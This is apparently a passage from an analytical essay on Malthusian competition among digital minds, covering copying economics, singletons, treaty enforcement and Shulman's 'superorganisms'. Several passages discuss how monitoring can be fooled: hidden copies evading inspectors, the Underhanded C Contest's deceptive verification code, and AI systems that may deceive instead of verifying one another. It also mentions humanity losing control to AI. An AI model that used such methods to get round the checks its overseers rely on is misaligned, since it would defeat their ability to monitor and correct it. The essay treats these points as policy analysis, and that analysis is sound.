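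Escape from the Malthusian equilibrium is not inevitable in Aoki's model, which puts Pomeranz's explanation of Britain's early industrialization into equations. Households first buy food and other necessities, then spend any surplus on raising children, and buy manufactured goods only if they are richer still. Manufacturing improves only when some people do it full-time. While everyone farms, any surplus goes into raising more children, who must also be fed, so nobody can stop farming.

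The economy escapes the Malthusian equilibrium if the population is below a threshold that depends on the supply of land. Families then have enough left over to want manufactured goods, and some workers can leave farming to make them. In Aoki's main case, the threshold is about 41% of the population at which the economy would otherwise settle.

On this account, Britain escaped because the threshold suddenly rose above its population. Coal replaced firewood, while cotton, sugar and timber arrived from the Americas. Using Pomeranz's estimates, Aoki treats these as adding 40 million acres to Britain's 23 million acres of crops and pasture, which multiplies the supply of land by 2.74. In his simulation, income per person then grows by nearly 2% a year. Farming's share of employment falls to 47% after 50 years and 2.5% after 250.

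The increase has to be sudden, because if it comes slowly, the population can grow to match it and everyone stays on the farm. Plagues and wars are not enough, because about 59% of the people would have to disappear at once. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population, and the Mongol invasion killed at most half of Hungary's.

But the 41% threshold depends on how large a surplus families need before they start buying manufactured goods, relative to the productivity of manufacturing. Aoki could not measure this ratio, so he chose a value for it. If he had chosen a value about a third lower, the economy in his model would have escaped without any new land. The model therefore explains how a Malthusian economy could remain stuck until a large enough shock arrived, but it cannot show that Britain's economy was stuck in this way.

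A similar shock would do much less for digital minds. In Aoki's model, the escape lasts only if population growth stays low relative to productivity growth, which with his figures means below about 8% a year. Human population growth never came close to that limit, and as people became richer they chose to have fewer children. A population of digital minds that doubled every year would far exceed it. At the 0.35% annual growth Aoki assumes for farming societies, people would take almost 300 years to fill a 2.74-fold increase in land, while minds that doubled every year would fill it in about a year and a half.

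Galor and Weil's mechanism could work faster with digital minds, because an enormous population of researchers would make discoveries quickly. But those researchers would also run out of discoveries sooner, and until then technology would still have to advance faster than the population grew through copying. The Malthusian farming economy lasted for thousands of years and was still temporary. However, escaping it depended on low human birth rates, which would not limit the copying of digital minds.

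### Ways the competition could end

A new technology could replace the dominant kind of mind without making anyone richer, as farming did when it replaced foraging. If Hanson's em era gave way to something else after a year or two, the new workers might be just as poor. An invention could end the competition only if it changed who could copy minds or made it safe for communities to ignore their rivals. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who kept hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. Some still live that way. A technology that let digital communities defend themselves with very few resources might give them the same protection.

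One competitor might also win outright. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration in a country that already had 15% could take it to 95%, enough to conquer the rest. Stagnation would make sudden leads like this less likely but give small leads more time to grow. A power with 15% of the world's resources, growing 0.1 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, would own 95% after about 4,700 years, unless the rivals were almost perfectly matched or combined against whoever was ahead.

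The winner could stop competing, but it might have lost any wish to live differently. Bostrom describes how some better values could survive such a contest. If minds could permanently bind themselves to an alliance and prove that they had done so, rival coalitions would bargain for undecided members. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on favorable terms, and their allies could not abandon them after the victory. Bostrom considers this route more wasteful and riskier than creating a singleton directly.

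A victory might also be temporary. Assadi notes that if a world government lasted a million years and then broke up, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. After the breakup, the world would return to competition. Suppose that in each century, competition has a 0.1% chance of giving way to a single power, and a single power has a 0.01% chance of breaking up. Neither state would be permanent, and over a long enough period the world would spend about 9% of its time in competition.

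Selection among groups could lead to a single power more gradually. Assadi and Bostrom both point to a long trend towards larger units of organization, from single cells to animals and from bands of foragers to large states. The cells in an animal mostly cooperate because animals compete as wholes. Groups of digital minds might suppress competition among their members for the same reason, and allow some rest or play if it made the group stronger. But each group would still have to keep up with the others, so it could not allow much that weakened it. The pressure would end only when one group was left, and Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

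A collapse would not reliably end the equilibrium. If a disaster destroyed all but one mind in a million but spared the factories, 20 doublings would restore the population. A disaster that also destroyed the factories and the knowledge of how to build them might give survivors time to organize themselves differently. If no minds survived, extinction would end the competition permanently.

Contact with another civilization could end the competition or restart it. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the same problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. A united civilization might conquer a competitive one and impose its own rules, or it might drop its protections for leisure and art to keep up with its new rival. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, after which nobody outside a group could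 threaten or rescue the minds in it.

Finally, the competitors might agree to stop, which depends on whether they could enforce the agreement.

### Very long or for ever

An exit that is unlikely in any given century can still be certain eventually, depending on how its probability changes over time. The table compares three cases.

| Chance of exit | Still inside after 100 centuries | Still inside after 10,000 centuries | Never leaves |
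|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every century | 90% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1% in the first century, halving every century | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% in the first century, 1/2 of that in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on | 95% | 91% | 0% |

If the chance of escape is constant, the equilibrium is metastable. If the chance halves every century, it adds up to only 2% over all time, so about 98% of worlds never escape. Strictly speaking, this second equilibrium is not absorbing at the start, because escape is still possible, but it soon becomes almost indistinguishable from an absorbing state.

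In the last row, the chance of exit also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the chances add up to infinity. The world is therefore sure to leave the equilibrium eventually. However, the probability of having left would take nearly 10^30 centuries to reach one half, so for planning purposes the state is effectively permanent.

The history of farming gives little guidance about which case applies. One exit in about 100 centuries suggests a chance of roughly 1% per century. But a single event is not enough to tell whether that chance was constant or rose over time, as Galor and Weil's model implies. Anyone looking back on an exit must also live after it, so they would see at least one however rare exits were.

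Someone unsure whether the equilibrium would be permanent should pay most attention to the possibility that its chance of ending is zero. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% probability that the equilibrium is absorbing, meaning it can never end, and a 90% probability that it has a constant 0.1% chance of ending each century. Her probability that it will still exist in a million years is then almost exactly 10%, nearly all of it from the absorbing case. The minds inside would learn very slowly which case they were in. If they started with the same estimates, 5,000 years without an exit would raise the 10% to only 10.5%, and 100,000 years to about 23%.

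A single power might be able to rapidly reduce its chance of breaking up. Bostrom suggests it could require every colony to want to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on to any successors. As technology improved, the power would make its checks stricter, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The power would be permanent only if the checks improved fast enough, and they would stop improving if technology did. Rival powers would find this harder, since none of them could set the checks for all.

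For a competitive equilibrium to be permanent, inventors would have to run out of discoveries that could end the competition, and any disaster would have to leave behind the means to restart it. No outsider with the power to stop it could ever arrive, and the competitors would have to remain unable or unwilling to make a lasting agreement. The hardest condition to meet is that no rival could ever win, even by luck, in billions of years. If one did win and then prevented its own break-up, the result would still be permanent, but it would be rule by a single power instead of competition.

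The competition could do permanent damage even if it were temporary. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says that the first settlers to pass through a region of space might gain a lasting advantage there. If locust-like settlers reached most galaxies first and burned them for fuel, ending the competition later would not restore them.

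## Could coordination prevent it or end it?

A Malthusian equilibrium can persist without anyone maintaining it, but preventing one would probably take deliberate action. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could prevent one for long. If a smaller power protects leisure within its borders, rivals that spend nothing on leisure grow faster, until the smaller power becomes insignificant or gives up the policy.

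The small model of copying can be used to estimate roughly how large this handicap is. An unregulated country ends up with 25 minds, a wage of 1 and an output of 50, of which its owners receive 25 as rent to invest. A country that keeps the wage at 1.5 by law ends up with about 11 minds and an output of 33. Its owners receive about 17, and its workers have almost 6 left after paying their running costs. If the workers spend this on leisure and growth depends on what the owners invest, the regulated country grows about two-thirds as fast.

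Suppose a regulated and an unregulated country start out equally rich. The unregulated one doubles its wealth every month, as Hanson expects of an em economy, and the regulated one every month and a half. After a year, the regulated country has about 6% of their combined wealth. If the unregulated country grew by 3% a year and the regulated one by 2%, the regulated country would still have 27% after a century. So Bostrom's argument is much more pressing for fast economies of digital minds than for today's states, which can keep policies that slow their growth for a long time. Assadi's example is countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

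A local power could still keep leisure that returns at least as much as it costs, but it would have difficulty keeping leisure that returns less. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the most likely regulations in an em economy are those that give a place a competitive advantage, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation.

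### Bostrom's remedies

One approach is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Faithful copying would not be enough, because growth and learning can also turn a contented mind into a competitor. Before altering itself, a mind could give a trusted copy the authority to reverse the change, but this would help only minds that wanted to stay as they were. Bostrom thinks reliable prevention might require a "fossilized" society that banned experiments, enhancement and reorganization, and he considers such a society undesirable in itself.

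Prevention would also come too late for people who are already willing to copy themselves and give up leisure. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He would use prevention only in clear cases, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

Bostrom's main remedy is to change what competition rewards. In the outsourcing scenario, a government could ban uploads from renting mental modules, but this would be expensive because modules do many tasks best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that stay conscious and keep doing the activities they enjoy. With a tax of 10% of the cost of a task, uploads would still outsource work that modules do at half the price, but would do a task themselves if modules saved only 5%. The singleton would need to restrain only those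 minds that threatened the resources eudaemonic agents live on, not eliminate every other kind of mind.

People who value conscious minds could in principle pay for them without any tax. Bostrom doubts that they would pay enough, partly because of a free-rider problem. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $100 to ensure that conscious minds exist in the far future, and that this would cost $10 million, or $10 each. No single person's $10 makes a noticeable difference, so each spends it on something else and conscious minds disappear. A compulsory $10 tax would leave all of them better off by their own standards.

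The permanent alliances that Bostrom thinks might form during a war lead to the same remedy. The winning alliance would have no outside rivals, but competition among its members could still undermine its constitution. To prevent this, it would need to tax different kinds of mind differently and perhaps ban the most dangerous kinds, which would effectively make it a singleton. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be fairly minimal, leaving most lives undisturbed and allowing experiments, since it could step in if one turned out badly.

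### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of his three conditions: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. This gives a lower bound on the probability of such a future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

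With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The 0.6 has to be the probability in worlds without a world government. That probability may be higher than the one across all possible worlds, because the mistrust that prevented a world government could also prevent agreements between states.

Assadi wants to show that dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one condition will hold, though not that much confidence in any single condition. Someone who gives each condition a 78% chance, assuming the others have failed, gets a bound of only about 1%. Assadi does not recommend any particular numbers.

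The formula is also valid only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Assadi presents this as a view that someone might take, but it can be doubted. Competition might happen to produce a future that people would have chosen anyway, or technology might keep changing too fast for any one practice to take over. If the chance of an evolutionary future without the three conditions is 80% instead of 100%, the bound falls from 0.21 to 0.17. Assadi also advises reducing the figure to account for the possibility that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. A 10% chance of that lowers the bound further, to 0.15. The true probability could still be much higher than the bound, because a world government might arise too late, break up or ignore the problem.

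The probability of a world government is hard to estimate. Existing international bodies have little power to coerce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building weapons, but it cannot force the country to stop. However, Assadi warns against considering only existing institutions. In the year 600, someone wondering which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. A world government could also arise through conquest, which might not require great wealth. A nuclear power that alone learned to block missiles might be able to conquer the others.

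### Limiting the number of copies

Some communities have limited their own numbers without help from a state. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to restrict the number of fishing licences. They divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everybody got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. A limit on copying digital minds would likewise restrict how many workers share a fixed resource, but an extra copy on a computer is much harder to see than a boat in the wrong place.

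A minimum wage for digital minds would face the same problem. Hanson told io9 that such a law could raise pay, but that the further it pushed wages above their natural level, the harder employers would try to evade it with hidden copies. Enforcement might have to be draconian. In the small model, a copy costs 1 to run, so an employer who secretly runs one instead of paying a legal wage of 1.5 saves 0.5. If inspectors catch one hidden copy in a hundred each pay period, the fine must exceed 50 to make cheating unprofitable. With a legal wage of 2.5, it must exceed 150.

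Inspectors might have more success looking for hardware. A hidden copy that works as fast as a legal one needs about as much computing power, and large data centres are hard to conceal. But inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing, because a computer licensed for weather forecasting could run a digital lawyer instead. Enforcing the limit could therefore require monitoring nearly all large-scale computing.

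Coordination would also have to cover nearly every country. Hanson expects most governments to be slow and cautious about the first ems, and the em economy to flourish in the few places that adopt them quickly. He thinks those places would soon dominate the world.

### Clans that hold out for higher pay

Copy clans might keep wages above running costs without any law. Hanson's *Boost For Being Best*, a draft addition to *The Age of Em*, estimates that if abilities follow the usual statistical distributions, the best of 10 billion people at a task should be just over 3% more productive than the second best and about 5% more productive than the third. Employers will pay the best clan's copies a little more than the second-best clan's, so the best clan can keep the difference. If its copies take this as leisure, each gets about 20 extra minutes off in a ten-hour working day.

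If the two best clans agree not to undercut each other and compete only with the third, their copies can take about 30 and 10 extra minutes of leisure a day instead of 20 and none, a gain of ten minutes for each copy. Hanson thinks these figures are too low, partly because the gaps between the best clans may be wider than he assumes. Each of the five richest people has recently been about 10% richer than the next, and a gap of that size between clans would give the best copies about an hour a day. He also accepts that a clan might spend its extra income on something other than leisure.

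A clan must also keep its own members from undercutting one another. In the small model, if six copies agree not to make more, each earns a wage of about 2 and has a surplus of about 1. If one of them secretly makes six more copies, the wage falls to 1.44. If that member collects its copies' earnings, its total surplus triples to about 3.1, while each of the other five loses more than half of its surplus. A contract could forbid this, but a copy that expects to be deleted if it goes without work has little to lose by breaking a contract.

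Hanson argues that competition would eliminate clans that could not coordinate, because they would never recover their spending on training and marketing. If so, the surviving clans would have found ways to discipline their members, but they would still face competition from outside the clan. In the io9 interview, Hanson expects some ems to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and willing to do any job. If such an em were only 3% less productive than the best clan, no clan could charge more than about 3% above the em's running cost.

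### Agreements between rivals

Powers that want to limit copying also have to trust each other enough to make a deal. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon and uses war to explain what can prevent a deal. If two states agreed on each side's chance of winning, they could divide what they were disputing based on those odds and avoid a war. But states often cannot prove their strength without weakening themselves. The United States, for example, might have trouble showing that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy plan one. Cryptographic methods that prove a claim without revealing anything else might solve this problem.

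Circumstances can also change after an agreement. Suppose both states accept that one has a 60% chance of winning a war and give it 60% of the disputed land. The land makes it stronger, so it may soon demand more. Jon Hovi and colleagues have suggested that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. Assadi thinks deposits could also support other agreements, including peace treaties. But a deposit works only if it is worth more than a state could gain by cheating. If secretly copying digital minds could give one state control of the world economy, no deposit would be large enough.

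Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a flaw in the software that the others miss. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert judges but accept fake nuclear weapons as real, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping them. In the winning program, a change in how many bytes the software analysed allowed an object with very little nuclear material to pass as a weapon.

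Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's, they may understand their own code no better than people understand their brains, and technology might also make deception easier. Better verification would not help with locust-like minds, since they would refuse the treaty.

### Superorganisms

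Copies may be better than people at keeping promises to one another. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each is willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. A member can accept deletion because other copies will continue its projects. Shulman compares such a member to a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if copies could take up her commitments each time.

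A superorganism, a group of copies of one saved mind, would be unusually trustworthy. Testers could learn the initial loyalties of every copy by studying that mind exhaustively, putting copies of it in staged situations and examining its software. If fresh copies regularly replaced old ones, none would run long enough for its values to change. The group could also limit its own numbers without contracts or courts, because its members would not want to defect.

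This discipline would also make competition harsher. Superorganisms could use short-lived workers and training experiments that self-interested minds would resist. When wages are at subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid other minds for hardware, so minds that depended on wages could no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms would fall behind one that allowed them.

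Shulman also considers a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-interested individuals. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while for superorganisms the losses would be no worse than everyday deletion, and with enough hardware they could restore their numbers in three or four doublings. The threat of retaliation, which has restrained human governments, might therefore not restrain superorganisms.

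However, superorganisms could also help end competition. Suppose two of them distrust each other but want to restrict a dangerous technology. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, that work throughout both territories. The inspectors run inside a protective program whose code anyone can read. Both sides can see what the inspectors see, and each inspector can raise the alarm independently. Messages are short and public so that nobody can hide secrets in them. The inspectors regularly return to an earlier saved state, which erases their memory of what they have seen. More superorganisms could join until the system covered the world.

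This addresses hidden copies in more detail than a minimum wage does, but it depends on the shared program doing what it appears to do. The Underhanded C Contest suggests that even experts might not be able to tell whether it does.

Shulman concludes that superorganisms reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a singleton with bad values. A government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, which would let it enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He suggests choosing, testing and training the first emulations very carefully, since they might form the superorganisms that run everything else.

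### Acting early and acting late

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that society should prepare early, because AI could speed up change so much that institutions would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error. One of its examples of a solution that people could not simply leave to a later superintelligence is an agreement to share power.

In the small model, an early limit on copying is much easier to introduce than a late one. The economy begins with four minds, each earning 2.5 and able to save 1.5. A limit of 11 minds would hold the wage at 1.5, and nobody would have to stop running. After unrestricted copying, there are 25 minds with no income to spare for lawyers, inspectors or a strike. Reducing the population to 11 to raise the wage to 1.5 would then require 14 minds to stop. Alternatively, all 25 could run at 44% of their former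 speed and together do the work of 11. None would have to die, but they would all experience less life in each calendar year.

At that stage, the owners could still afford to pay the minds more. They receive 25 in rent, and an extra 0.5 for each of the 25 minds would cost 12.5. This would work only if new copies had no right to the same payment. The owners would also have to agree among themselves to pay it, because an owner who paid alone would have less to invest than the others.

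Wealth might make such an agreement easier. Assadi notes that as people become richer, each extra dollar usually matters less to them, so they have less reason to risk a fight over it. This could apply to rich owners but not to workers at subsistence. He also warns that this tendency is a fact about present human psychology. Competition might favour owners who always want more, just as it might produce workers who no longer want it to end.

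There is also a case for waiting. Nobody yet knows which traits competition would threaten or how to verify a treaty, so early rules could protect the wrong things. But some early measures mainly keep options open. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone space colonization until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. A government can later lift a limit that proves unnecessary, but it may never be able to recall a probe, and it can reduce an existing population only by deleting minds or slowing them down. Even a temporary limit would require the leading powers to cooperate, and a state that expected to win the race might refuse. If early efforts fail, the remaining hopes are a late agreement among owners or an unplanned end to the competition.

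### The dangers of success

Any power strong enough to control evolution everywhere could also rule badly everywhere. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's essay "The Totalitarian Threat", which describes a global totalitarian state as the worst case for human freedom. Without an outside world for comparison, its leaders would have no direct evidence that people could live better. They could not borrow ideas from freer countries, but with no rival to overtake them, they would not need to. Stagnation might even make them safer, since forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

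Bostrom says that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. He leaves open what people should promote now. The answer depends on how bad competition would be. Suppose, with made-up values, that a good singleton is worth 10,000 and a tyrannical one −10,000. If competition would lead to a future worth 100, creating a singleton is the better bet when its chance of being good is above 50.5%. If competition would lead to a future worth 5,000, that chance has to be above 75%.

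A well-meaning world government could also decay. Assadi reports Hanson's argument that animals, machines, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age. When a firm declines, competitors can take its customers, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. Hanson writes elsewhere that civilizations need ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". A world government could deliberately keep some of these. Assadi points out that in a future people had chosen, businesses might still compete for customers and politicians for votes. This answers part of Hanson's worry, but they would compete under the government's constitution, which would itself face no competition.

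Carlsmith compares the dangers of control to those of guilds and monopolies, which get worse at their work while they keep newcomers out. Stopping locust-like minds might require forbidding people to create them and limiting space colonization, reproduction, technology and military power. This reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He says people who argue for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get stagnation or tyranny instead. He also doubts that anyone could exercise such control well, because selection operates at many levels at once and it is unclear what stopping all of it would mean.

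Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control, at least over locust-like values. An audience member proposed banning only those values, and Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier, provided that no other values had a dangerous advantage. Such a ban would interfere with fewer lives than a general limit on growth, but enforcing it would still require looking everywhere for agents with locust-like values.

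Assadi doubts that deliberate effort would achieve much, measured by how many percentage points it would take off the probability of a bad outcome. Competition is most worrying if leaders have little influence over history, and in that case people trying to prevent it now probably have little influence too. But influence may change over time. Assadi notes that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government, so past failures to coordinate are limited evidence about what future powers could do. He suggests that agreements among many powers may be a more promising aim than a world government.
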